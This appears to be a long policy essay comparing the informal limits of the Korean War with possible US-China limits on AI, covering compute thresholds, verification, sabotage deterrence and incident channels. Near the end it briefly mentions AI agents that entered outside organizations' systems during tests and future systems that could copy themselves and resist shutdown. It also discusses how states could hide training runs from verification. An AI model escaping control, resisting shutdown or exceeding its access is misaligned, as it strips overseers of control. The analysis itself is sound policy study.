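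The two findings about precedent are more consistent than they seem. If there is only one old frontier, both governments will look to the same line, but if there are several, each can choose the one that suits it, and a better-preserved record gives them more to choose from. In 1950 the Yalu had no rival as the border between Korea and China, while an army that had moved past the 38th parallel could choose between two "waists" and any number of buffer zones.

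Precedent also does not explain when a government will act on a claim. Abramson and Carter's *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* shows that states made most territorial claims in Europe when the region's great powers were in crisis, as in 1848 and 1870. The old borders had been available as precedents for years, but the powers that might have punished a claim were now busy elsewhere. Kim Il Sung made a similar calculation in June 1950 when he attacked a line he did not expect the Americans to defend.

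### How governments get around a line

Political scientist Dan Altman studies governments that don't intend to respect a line but want to avoid starting a war over it. Their usual method is the fait accompli, in which one side takes something before the other can respond and bets that it will accept the loss rather than fight to reverse it. His evidence includes territorial crises since 1918 and detailed studies of two Cold War crises. In one, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into the western half of the city without attacking anyone. The Western powers got around the blockade by air, so the Soviet Union had to either shoot down the aircraft or let them through.

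Altman argues that a red line (a limit that one side threatens to enforce) is more likely to be exploited if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or hard to verify. Each of these weaknesses lets the other side gain something without clearly crossing the line.

A line is arbitrary in this sense if little sets it apart from other lines close by. In the earlier example, each side lost 81 when a limit collapsed. Suppose an open advance would gain 10 and carry a 25 percent chance of collapse. The expected loss is about 20, so the advance is not worth making. Now suppose the same ground can be taken in ten steps, each gaining 1 with a 1 percent chance of collapse. Each step has an expected loss of only 0.81, so it is worth taking. This is the danger with a rule like the five-mile margin that the Joint Chiefs briefly ordered in November 1950. If it had been a promise to China, nobody would have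 widened the war over a bomb that fell four and a half miles from the border, or over a later one that fell four miles away. The river itself allowed no such small steps, at least for bombers.

"No bombing beyond the Yalu" specified the place more precisely than the act. It did not settle whether a pilot could chase a MiG across the river, photograph an airfield, or wait above it for enemy planes to take off. American fighter pilots took advantage of this ambiguity, and nobody on the other side treated their flights as bombing. The rule also protected Chinese territory but not Chinese interests on the Korean bank, so the raid on Suiho could cut off electricity that Manchuria used without any bombs landing in China.

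Verification was the rule's strongest point, since the Americans could not have bombed Antung without the Chinese noticing. The part of the rule that both sides could observe survived the whole war, and the parts with gaps gave way. Altman's account would predict this, but one would also expect it if the Americans were simply avoiding the most dangerous acts, since a bombing campaign in China was far more likely to start a larger war than a few fighters over the river.

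A government must sometimes choose between a limit that is easy to check and one that applies early enough to be worth enforcing. In *Red Lines in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, Altman and Miller compare limits that an outside power might back with threats against a state developing nuclear weapons. It could forbid the state to enrich uranium, build a weapon or test one. A test is easy to detect, but by then the state already has a bomb. A ban on building one applies earlier, but inspectors may not find the workshop.

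### What an arbitrary line needs

A line is arbitrary, in the ordinary sense, if a different one could have served as well. Such a line can hold, but the experiments and the borders suggest that it needs several kinds of support.

A line can hold by convention only if neither side has too much to gain by crossing it. In the bargaining games, a feature of the map lost its influence as the players had more to fight over, and a government that already has a line is also tempted to cross it. Expectations can outweigh the modest gain from a raid over a river, but they are unlikely to outweigh the gain from conquering a country, which is what the 38th parallel would have had to prevent in June and October 1950.

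For convention alone to hold a line, there must be no rival lines, or the side that would benefit from them must at least find them less attractive. A government that wants to keep a limit can therefore weaken it by proposing too many sensible alternatives.

Prior use helps a limit hold because each side can predict what others will do from what they have done. But that record takes time to build. Bombers were already in the habit of stopping at the Yalu before the MiG threat made the habit useful. A side that wants a new limit during a crisis has no such record and has to find a substitute.

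The obvious substitute is to announce the limit. In 1993, Russell Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of an announcement in a game where two players had to agree on one of two outcomes. One gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other gave the reverse. With no further help, the players reached the first player's favourite outcome 19 percent of the time. That rose to 96 percent when the first player could send a message about what he would do, although nothing bound him to keep his word. Even letting him choose first, without revealing his choice to the other player, raised the figure to 62 percent.

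The message in Cooper's experiment worked because a sender who expected to be believed had no reason to go back on it. A government that warns it will fight over a line, however, may prefer not to once the enemy has crossed, which is why Acheson could doubt Zhou's message about the parallel. Also, only one player in the experiment could speak, while hostile governments can each announce a line that suits them.

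Altman makes a similar point about official statements in slides published by the research company NSI (2018). He writes that a clear declaration of policy "is no panacea", and that a tripwire, a small force placed where an attacker would have to fight it, is often the best way to deter a fait accompli. His example is West Berlin. The Western garrisons there could not have stopped the Soviet army, but the Soviets could not have taken the city without killing American, British and French soldiers. He adds that deploying a tripwire can itself provoke the other side.

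Troops stationed as a tripwire make a response more likely whether or not anyone sees the line as a natural place to stop. American troops have been in South Korea since the armistice, so the fact that the armistice line has lasted so long is weak evidence that convention alone can keep armies apart.

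## The case that AI limits could be built by convention

AI systems improve by degrees. One model can almost carry out a cyberattack on its own, the next manages it occasionally and the one after that does it reliably, with no clear boundary between them. Governments therefore have far fewer obvious limits to choose from than the armies in Korea, which could stop at a coastline or a frontier, or refrain from using nuclear weapons.

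Someone who accepts Schelling's account of Korea can grant all this and still think limits on AI are possible. If the bombers stopped at the Yalu mainly because of what each side expected, as Schelling thought, states could do without a river if they had another way to create that expectation. They could name a line, repeat it until officials in both capitals took it for granted, and keep to it even when crossing it would be useful.

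The best Korean War precedent for building AI limits by convention is the limit on atomic weapons, which grew stronger mainly because one president after another did not use the bomb. The 38th parallel is a counterexample, because armies crossed it even though governments had constantly referred to it. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether states would observe a limit after naming it.

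States that want a limit on AI have one advantage over the armies in Korea, because they can talk before they need the line. In the earlier example with ten possible lines, a river that each side picked with probability 0.8 cut the expected loss from 91 to 42. Suppose there is no river, but both governments publicly name the same line and each then picks it with probability 0.9. They match about 81 percent of the time, and the expected loss falls to about 27. On these invented numbers, an announcement works better than a river, provided both governments mean the same thing by it.

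### Who argues for it

Few writers make this whole argument about AI. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth come close in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which reviews past attempts to limit weapons. They conclude that success depends on whether a limit is feasible and whether states want one, given how useful and how horrible the weapon seems. A clear rule is more feasible than a complicated one, which was also Schelling's point about gas, but they do not suggest that clarity could make up for states' lack of interest in a limit. They think a ban on all military AI is unrealistic but that narrower limits may be possible.

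In an earlier paper, *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed narrower measures. One was an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other, modelled on the 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Another was to declare some areas off limits to autonomous systems, which would give an AI limit a geographic boundary, as the Yalu was for the bombers.

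Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, the others would sabotage its projects, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter each state from trying. But a government can avoid provoking its rivals only if it knows what they would consider a provocation. Their scheme therefore also needs a recognized line between ordinary AI development and a bid for dominance.

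Others recommend similar steps for practical reasons. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the United States and China should cooperate on practical matters while they compete. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei wanted governments to add ways of verifying each other's commitments next, and then a global alert system. Starting small would give states a record of keeping limits before they had to rely on a more demanding one.

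### Human control over nuclear weapons

The clearest AI limit that both the United States and China have declared dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's account contained the same commitment. Both governments also said the leaders favoured developing military AI prudently and responsibly.

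The statement has the form that Schelling thought enemies could most easily recognize. Either a person decides to use nuclear weapons or a machine does, and nobody has to work out how much machine decision-making is too much. The statement also followed a similar commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made in 2022. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to join them.

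But this limit may not be a convention. A president or party leader has strong reasons to keep the launch decision away from a machine, even if the rival hands its own decision to one. If neither government ever wanted to automate the decision, the Lima statement recorded two separate preferences that happened to match.

The rival's conduct would matter more if a government came to fear that a first strike could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union had that fear during the Cold War and built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if the leadership was dead. Soviet officers apparently kept a human crew in it. A government in that position might be tempted to remove the crew, but would be more willing to keep it if it expected its rival to do the same.

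The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the software that warns of an attack, estimates its size or recommends targets. A leader with a few minutes to decide might have little to go on except that software's output. The limit that the United States shares with China is also narrower than the one in its own 2022 policy, in which it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decision.

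### One dialogue with two names

The two governments have had more trouble keeping up talks about AI. Fudan University traces the official talks to a summit in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. More than two years then passed without another official round.

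President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). That September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

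The American and Chinese announcements match almost word for word, except for the name of the technology. The American text, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), establishes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". In both, the stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

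The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. The Chinese ministry's list of eight results does not mention this agreement, and Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The day after the list came out, PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of AI.

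The difference is probably harmless for now, because both names cover the same technology. Trump says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A later American official could claim that a limit on SI applied only to such systems, while a Chinese official who had agreed to a limit on AI thought it covered every targeting program in service. Governments that put a limit into words need a shared vocabulary, which the two sides in Korea could do without because each could see where the other's bombs fell.

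Neither government has publicly defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

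The channel could help the two governments build a limit, though it is not one itself, since neither side gives anything up by reporting an accident. By apologizing for the strafing of a Soviet airfield in October 1950, Washington showed Moscow that it considered the crossing a breach. A Chinese report that a model had escaped its developer's control and entered American networks would send a similar message. After several such reports, each government would have a better idea of what the other considered unacceptable, even without a written definition. The channel would lose much of its value if one side learned of a serious incident from the newspapers instead.

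Some American officials want the dialogue to go no further. Trump posted on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports.

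This opposition makes a treaty unlikely, but it is less of an obstacle to a convention. A government can observe a limit without creating an institution or accepting anyone's authority, as Truman's did at the Yalu. Regular contact may help such habits form. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable (carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

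### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the limit from him. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

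The first version is close to an all-or-none rule. The other two apply only to "major" actions or operations, and the last covers only launching them. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without asking anyone would break the first version but probably not the others.

The Pentagon's policy suggests that Bessent meant the narrower rule. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. To accept a rule requiring a human in any military decision that AI makes, the United States would have had to tighten that policy considerably, and Bessent announced no such change.

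China's public account does not confirm any of the three versions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is consistent with what Bessent said, but it is a remark by Xi, not an agreement between the two leaders, and it does not mention military decisions. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported the same nuclear commitment.

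Bessent also had some reason to present the result favorably, since he was listing the achievements of Trump's trip. His account of a private conversation may still be accurate. Chinese officials could have left it out because they had not settled the wording or did not want to discuss their armed forces in public. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

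The ten-line example gives a rough idea of how much damage the ambiguity could do. Suppose again that each side picks the named line with probability 0.9, but the name has two possible meanings and each side adopts one at random. The two sides then match only about 41 percent of the time, and the expected loss rises from 27 to 63. That is still better than choosing blindly among ten lines, but worse than having the river and no announcement.

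A limit can last even if its wording is vague. Ridgway's authority to strike the Manchurian bases also depended on an undefined "major" attack, and that limit lasted, partly because the Chinese could stay well below any reasonable threshold. "Major" might work the same way for AI if armies stayed far from the boundary. They are more likely to operate close to it, because letting a machine act without waiting for a person saves time, which is a large advantage in combat. The word "involved" is even harder to interpret. It could describe an officer who approves every target, one who switches on a thousand drones in the morning, or one who watches a screen and could in theory stop the machine.

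The most promising part of the Shenzhen understanding may be the phrase "human control". Biden and Xi used it about nuclear weapons in 2024, and Xi used it about AI in general in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in New York, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, that he hoped to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. Officials under two American presidents have now expressed much the same idea to the same Chinese leader. A conventional line would have to start with this kind of repetition, though so far the phrase is more a shared slogan than a rule.

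### Round numbers of computation

Governments have also set compute thresholds, which are based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, or ten trillion trillion, and the main American measures use 10²⁶.

| Measure | Threshold | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
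| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notification, risk assessment and incident reports | Duties in force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| US export rule on model weights, January 2025 | 10²⁶ | A licence to export the weights of some closed models | Abandoned in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Safety reports; for the largest developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
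| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

Nothing special happens to a model at either number. The European figure covered the most advanced models of 2023, including GPT-4, while the American figure was above any model then known. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, training computation rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about a year and a half, so the choice between the two numbers largely determined when the rules would start to apply.

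The numbers are round for the same reason that Schelling's car salesman would settle at $2,500. A legislator who proposed 3.7 × 10²⁵ would have had to defend the 3.7, and a power of ten invites less argument. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but California's legislature put the order's number, 10²⁶, into a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and into the one he signed in 2025, and New York adopted it as well. Lawmakers who disagreed about much else could agree on 10²⁶ because the order had already used it.

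This is good evidence that a number with no natural basis can become the obvious one to choose. It is much weaker evidence that anyone would stop at such a number, because none of these laws forbids developers to cross it. They require paperwork from those that do. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold, and nobody regarded that as a breach.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would use computation as a real limit. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, another power of ten. The cap would face the problem that Schelling described with ten bombs and eleven. A run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be hardly more dangerous than one at the cap, and a rival might prefer to overlook it. A buyer and a salesman have to agree on a round price only once, but developers would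 have to respect the cap every time they trained a model.

Critics also doubt that computation measures danger well. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, writing the same year, still considered thresholds a useful first filter, because developers can estimate the computation before they train a model. A defender of conventional limits could add that states can stop at a line even if it doesn't track danger closely. That only partly answers Hooker, because if developers learn to build dangerous models with far less computation, a government that keeps to the cap gives up a great deal for little safety and will soon abandon the cap.

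The two numbers are also competing candidates for a limit, and even a shared number would not set quite the same limit everywhere. The European Commission's guidelines count computation used to produce synthetic training data, which California's law does not mention. More important, 10²⁶ is so far a precedent on only the American side of any limit between Washington and Beijing. The numbers have spread among American and European lawmakers, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold and apply to services offered to the public.

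### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Scientists and campaigners have tried to speed up the process by asking governments to name red lines together. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on five things that AI systems should not do. These included copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people to build weapons of mass destruction. The researchers agreed even though Lebow's criticism of Schelling suggests that experts from such different countries would disagree about which lines were obvious. But they had the advantage of meeting in person, and none of them held military command.

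The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. Its initial supporters, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations, urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Enforcement goes beyond convention, but the organizers were also asking governments to name the red lines, which is the first step in building a convention.

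The Call offered examples of possible lines but did not choose among them. The examples included bans on giving AI control of nuclear weapons, on lethal autonomous weapons, on mass surveillance and on systems that copy themselves. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it left governments with the harder task of working out which one of many reasonable candidates the others would accept.

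With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and American policy makes one unlikely soon. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Security Council for shared rules. Washington and Beijing have made matching statements on only one of the Call's examples, human control over nuclear weapons, and they did so ten months before the Call began.

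## What the Korean limits had that AI limits may lack

If Washington and Beijing named a limit on AI, they would still have to keep it, and in Korea that took more than both sides expecting the same limit. The Chinese would have noticed an air raid on Antung at once. Few American leaders thought such a raid would win the war, and both sides had aircraft ready to retaliate. Governments commanded the pilots, and the Yalu River was a fixed boundary. Most proposed limits on AI lack at least one of these advantages, and some lack all of them.

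### Seeing a crossing

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions, so a rival that finds the building still has to find out what its chips are doing.

Large sites are easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure a site's size by its number of H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of cooling units as hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container.

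A small site can still do a lot of training. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. The table applies the same rate to larger sites.

| H100 chips at the site | What it looks like from above | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
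|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A building with a conspicuous cooling plant | About a day |
| 1,000 | A hospital or supermarket | About 11 days |
| 100 | A shipping container | About 16 weeks |

A training run on 1,000 chips, in a building that satellites cannot pick out, could therefore break the proposed cap in less than two weeks. A higher cap of 10²⁶ would be easier to police, since the same chips would need about three years to reach it.

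Where satellites fail, researchers can use sales records. With these and other sources, they have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think closer work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger site would be difficult to hide.

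Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. States could use these now, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues think a determined cheat could probably get around the technical methods until researchers substantially improve them. A developer might also split one training run among several small sites, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

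The Korean limits did not require each side to see everything the other did, however. Stalin hid his pilots' involvement, the Americans found out, and the war stayed limited. Two governments could similarly keep a limit on AI if each noticed the violations large enough to matter.

The Americans met the MiGs in the air almost daily and could judge how large the threat was, whoever was flying. A government that suspects a secret training run may not learn how capable the model is until the rival uses it. A violation of an AI limit is also harder to undo. Stalin could have called his pilots home, and the Americans would have noticed their absence. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that nobody knows how to prove that a trained model has been deleted. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, take up only about a terabyte for the largest openly available models,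 and developers routinely make many copies during training.

### What a government could gain by crossing

A side keeps to a line as long as the gain from crossing is smaller than the physical burden of crossing plus the expected loss if the limit collapses. In the Korean examples, a raid gained a side 2 or 10, and a collapse lost it 81. Now suppose a government thinks a forbidden training run has a one in five chance of giving it a lead its rival could never close, and it values such a lead at 1,000. The expected gain is 200, so the government goes ahead even if it is certain the limit will collapse. A decisive lead might also reduce the loss from a collapse, because the winner would have less to fear from the loser.

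A raid on Manchuria offered no comparable gain. The largest prize in the Korean War was control of the whole peninsula, and armies that expected to win it crossed the 38th parallel.

Fear of the model itself could restrain a government. Suppose the same training run also has a 10 percent chance of producing a system its makers cannot control, with a loss of 1,500. That cuts the expected gain from 200 to 50, so a 62 percent chance of collapse is now enough to deter the government. If the chance of losing control is 15 percent instead, the run has an expected loss even if no rival would respond. Whether the limit holds thus depends on small differences between guesses that nobody can check, whereas the generals in Korea could at least count the aircraft in Manchuria.

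A government that held back only because it feared losing control would not be following a convention. But this fear may not be enough to hold it back if it expects its rival to go ahead, because it would then face the danger from the rival's model anyway and might also fall behind. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that one-sided restraint can put a country at a disadvantage without reducing the risk much. Two governments that both fear losing control may therefore still need to expect restraint from each other.

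Experts disagree about whether a lead in AI could be decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that it could, because AI systems that did all the research on their successors might turn a small lead into an enormous one. They quote Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, expects slower change. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that very capable AI will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Even a brilliant discovery would need testing, and someone would still have to manufacture the product.

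If Mazarr is right, the gain from crossing is closer to what it was in Korea. A one in five chance of a lead worth 50 is worth only 10, and a 13 percent chance of collapse would outweigh it. But governments will act on what they believe a lead is worth, whether or not he is right. His RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that states would race all-out because they expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to become better at withstanding a rival's advances, which would also make a lead less valuable to the rival.

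### The threat of sabotage

In the Korean War, the American commander had authority from April 1951 to bomb the Manchurian bases in reprisal for a major air attack, and he had the bombers to do it. The best-known proposal for an equivalent in AI is a threat of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even if attacked first.

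Nuclear deterrence relies on threats to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM states would threaten to stop a rival's bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly interfering with a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. Governments would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill civilians.

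Critics object that nobody knows which act would trigger the sabotage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford notes that the trigger in the nuclear case is a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the trigger for MAIM, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. But AI already does part of this research, and its share could grow with every new model. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, warns that a state could advance in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack.

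An unclear trigger could also lead a government to attack by mistake. In an example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. Mazarr fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could result in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

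Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Ridgway's "major" attack was just as vague, but the Chinese could stay well below that level and carry on with the war. An AI company, by contrast, has to make its systems better at programming to keep up with its competitors. That also makes them better at AI research, so the company moves toward the trigger just by improving its product.

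MAIM has another weakness that the threat of reprisal in Korea did not. American bombs on Manchuria would have destroyed railways and factories that China could keep by holding back. Sabotage under MAIM would mainly destroy the forbidden project, which a government would have to give up anyway if it obeyed the limit. Hendrycks and Khoja quote RAND researchers who make this objection. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of escaping sabotage and would then bring a lead worth 1,000. Trying is worth 100 on average, minus what the government spends on it. The threat deters only if that spending is high or the sabotage also destroys something else.

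Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and would slow the project down, and that a rival that refused all inspection would reveal its intentions. They also consider today's developers easy targets because their security is weak and their data centres are too large to hide underground. MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress.

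Attacks on power grids or factories would take away things a government could have kept by obeying the limits, as bombing Manchuria would have done, but they could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat would deter governments only if they believed it. After months of war in Korea, each side had seen what the other's aircraft could do. No government has a comparable record of sabotaging a rival's AI projects or of deliberately sparing them.

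MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or the large data centres that house them. A rival could monitor these sites much more easily than research progress, but states would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Governments and companies

Washington could call off MacArthur's first raid on the Yalu bridges with a single order. No government commands AI companies this way. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models. Barnett expects the companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation. MIRI adds that a government may be afraid to stop its own companies because it could then lose the race.

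Company control also makes a violation harder to interpret. An American bomber over Antung would have meant that Washington had either ordered the flight or lost control of its air force. If an American company broke a limit on training, Beijing could not easily tell whether the government had approved the violation, ignored it or not known about it. Washington would have less doubt about a Chinese company, since leading Chinese firms have close ties to the state and must assist it when asked.

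But the military chain of command in Korea did not always enforce the limits. Sabre pilots chased MiGs into Manchuria, and some senior officers knew. MacArthur, without asking, lifted the bar on sending non-Korean troops to the border. AI companies may even be easier to control in one respect, because they depend on a few suppliers. Governments that controlled these suppliers would not have to supervise every engineer. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms make the fast memory the processors need.

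Companies can also hold back on their own. Roytburg reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. But a rival government could hardly rely on such restraint.

Control over suppliers is much less effective once a company has published a model's weights. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Anyone with a copy and a small cluster could use the model, regardless of what the government that first allowed the training had promised.

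### Accidents

After American jets strafed a Soviet airfield by mistake in October 1950, Washington could find out what had happened by questioning two pilots. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered outside organizations' systems during tests. One of those organizations was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* headlined the case "OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face". Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had kept his staff from using them for defence, so they used an open Chinese model.

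If an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry's network, the intrusion might look exactly like espionage. Beijing would need to know quickly whether anyone had ordered it. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could help, because an early report is more likely after an accident than after an attack.

Suppose Beijing at first thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to report 80 percent of accidents within a day, and to falsely report an accident after 20 percent of attacks. If a report arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises from 50 to 80 percent. But if a day passes without one, the chance that it was an attack rises to 80 percent. Silence is therefore more alarming when both sides normally use the channel.

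Silence could also mean that the company had not noticed the intrusion or had not told its government. The channel will work well only if companies have to report such incidents quickly, which Barnett recommends for other reasons. The two governments would also have to accept some admissions they could not check. Moscow could inspect the damage to its airfield, but a government that receives the records of an AI agent's actions would have to trust that they are complete.

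The strafing was also over in minutes. Barnett discusses future systems that could copy themselves to new servers and resist being shut down. If one escaped, an apology would be of little use, and the two governments would need the channel to coordinate a response.

### When the line moves

Unlike the limit at the Yalu, a fixed limit on training compute loosens over time. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so the same limit allows more dangerous models every year.

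Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. The range is wide partly because researchers often do not know how much computation companies used, and because benchmarks can exaggerate progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that put the factor at 2 to 6, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues for a much higher one.

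Suppose two governments cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP because models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP have become dangerous. The cap then leaves a 100-fold safety margin.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough for a dangerous model | Cap that would keep the same margin after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 6.6 years | 2.5 × 10²³ |
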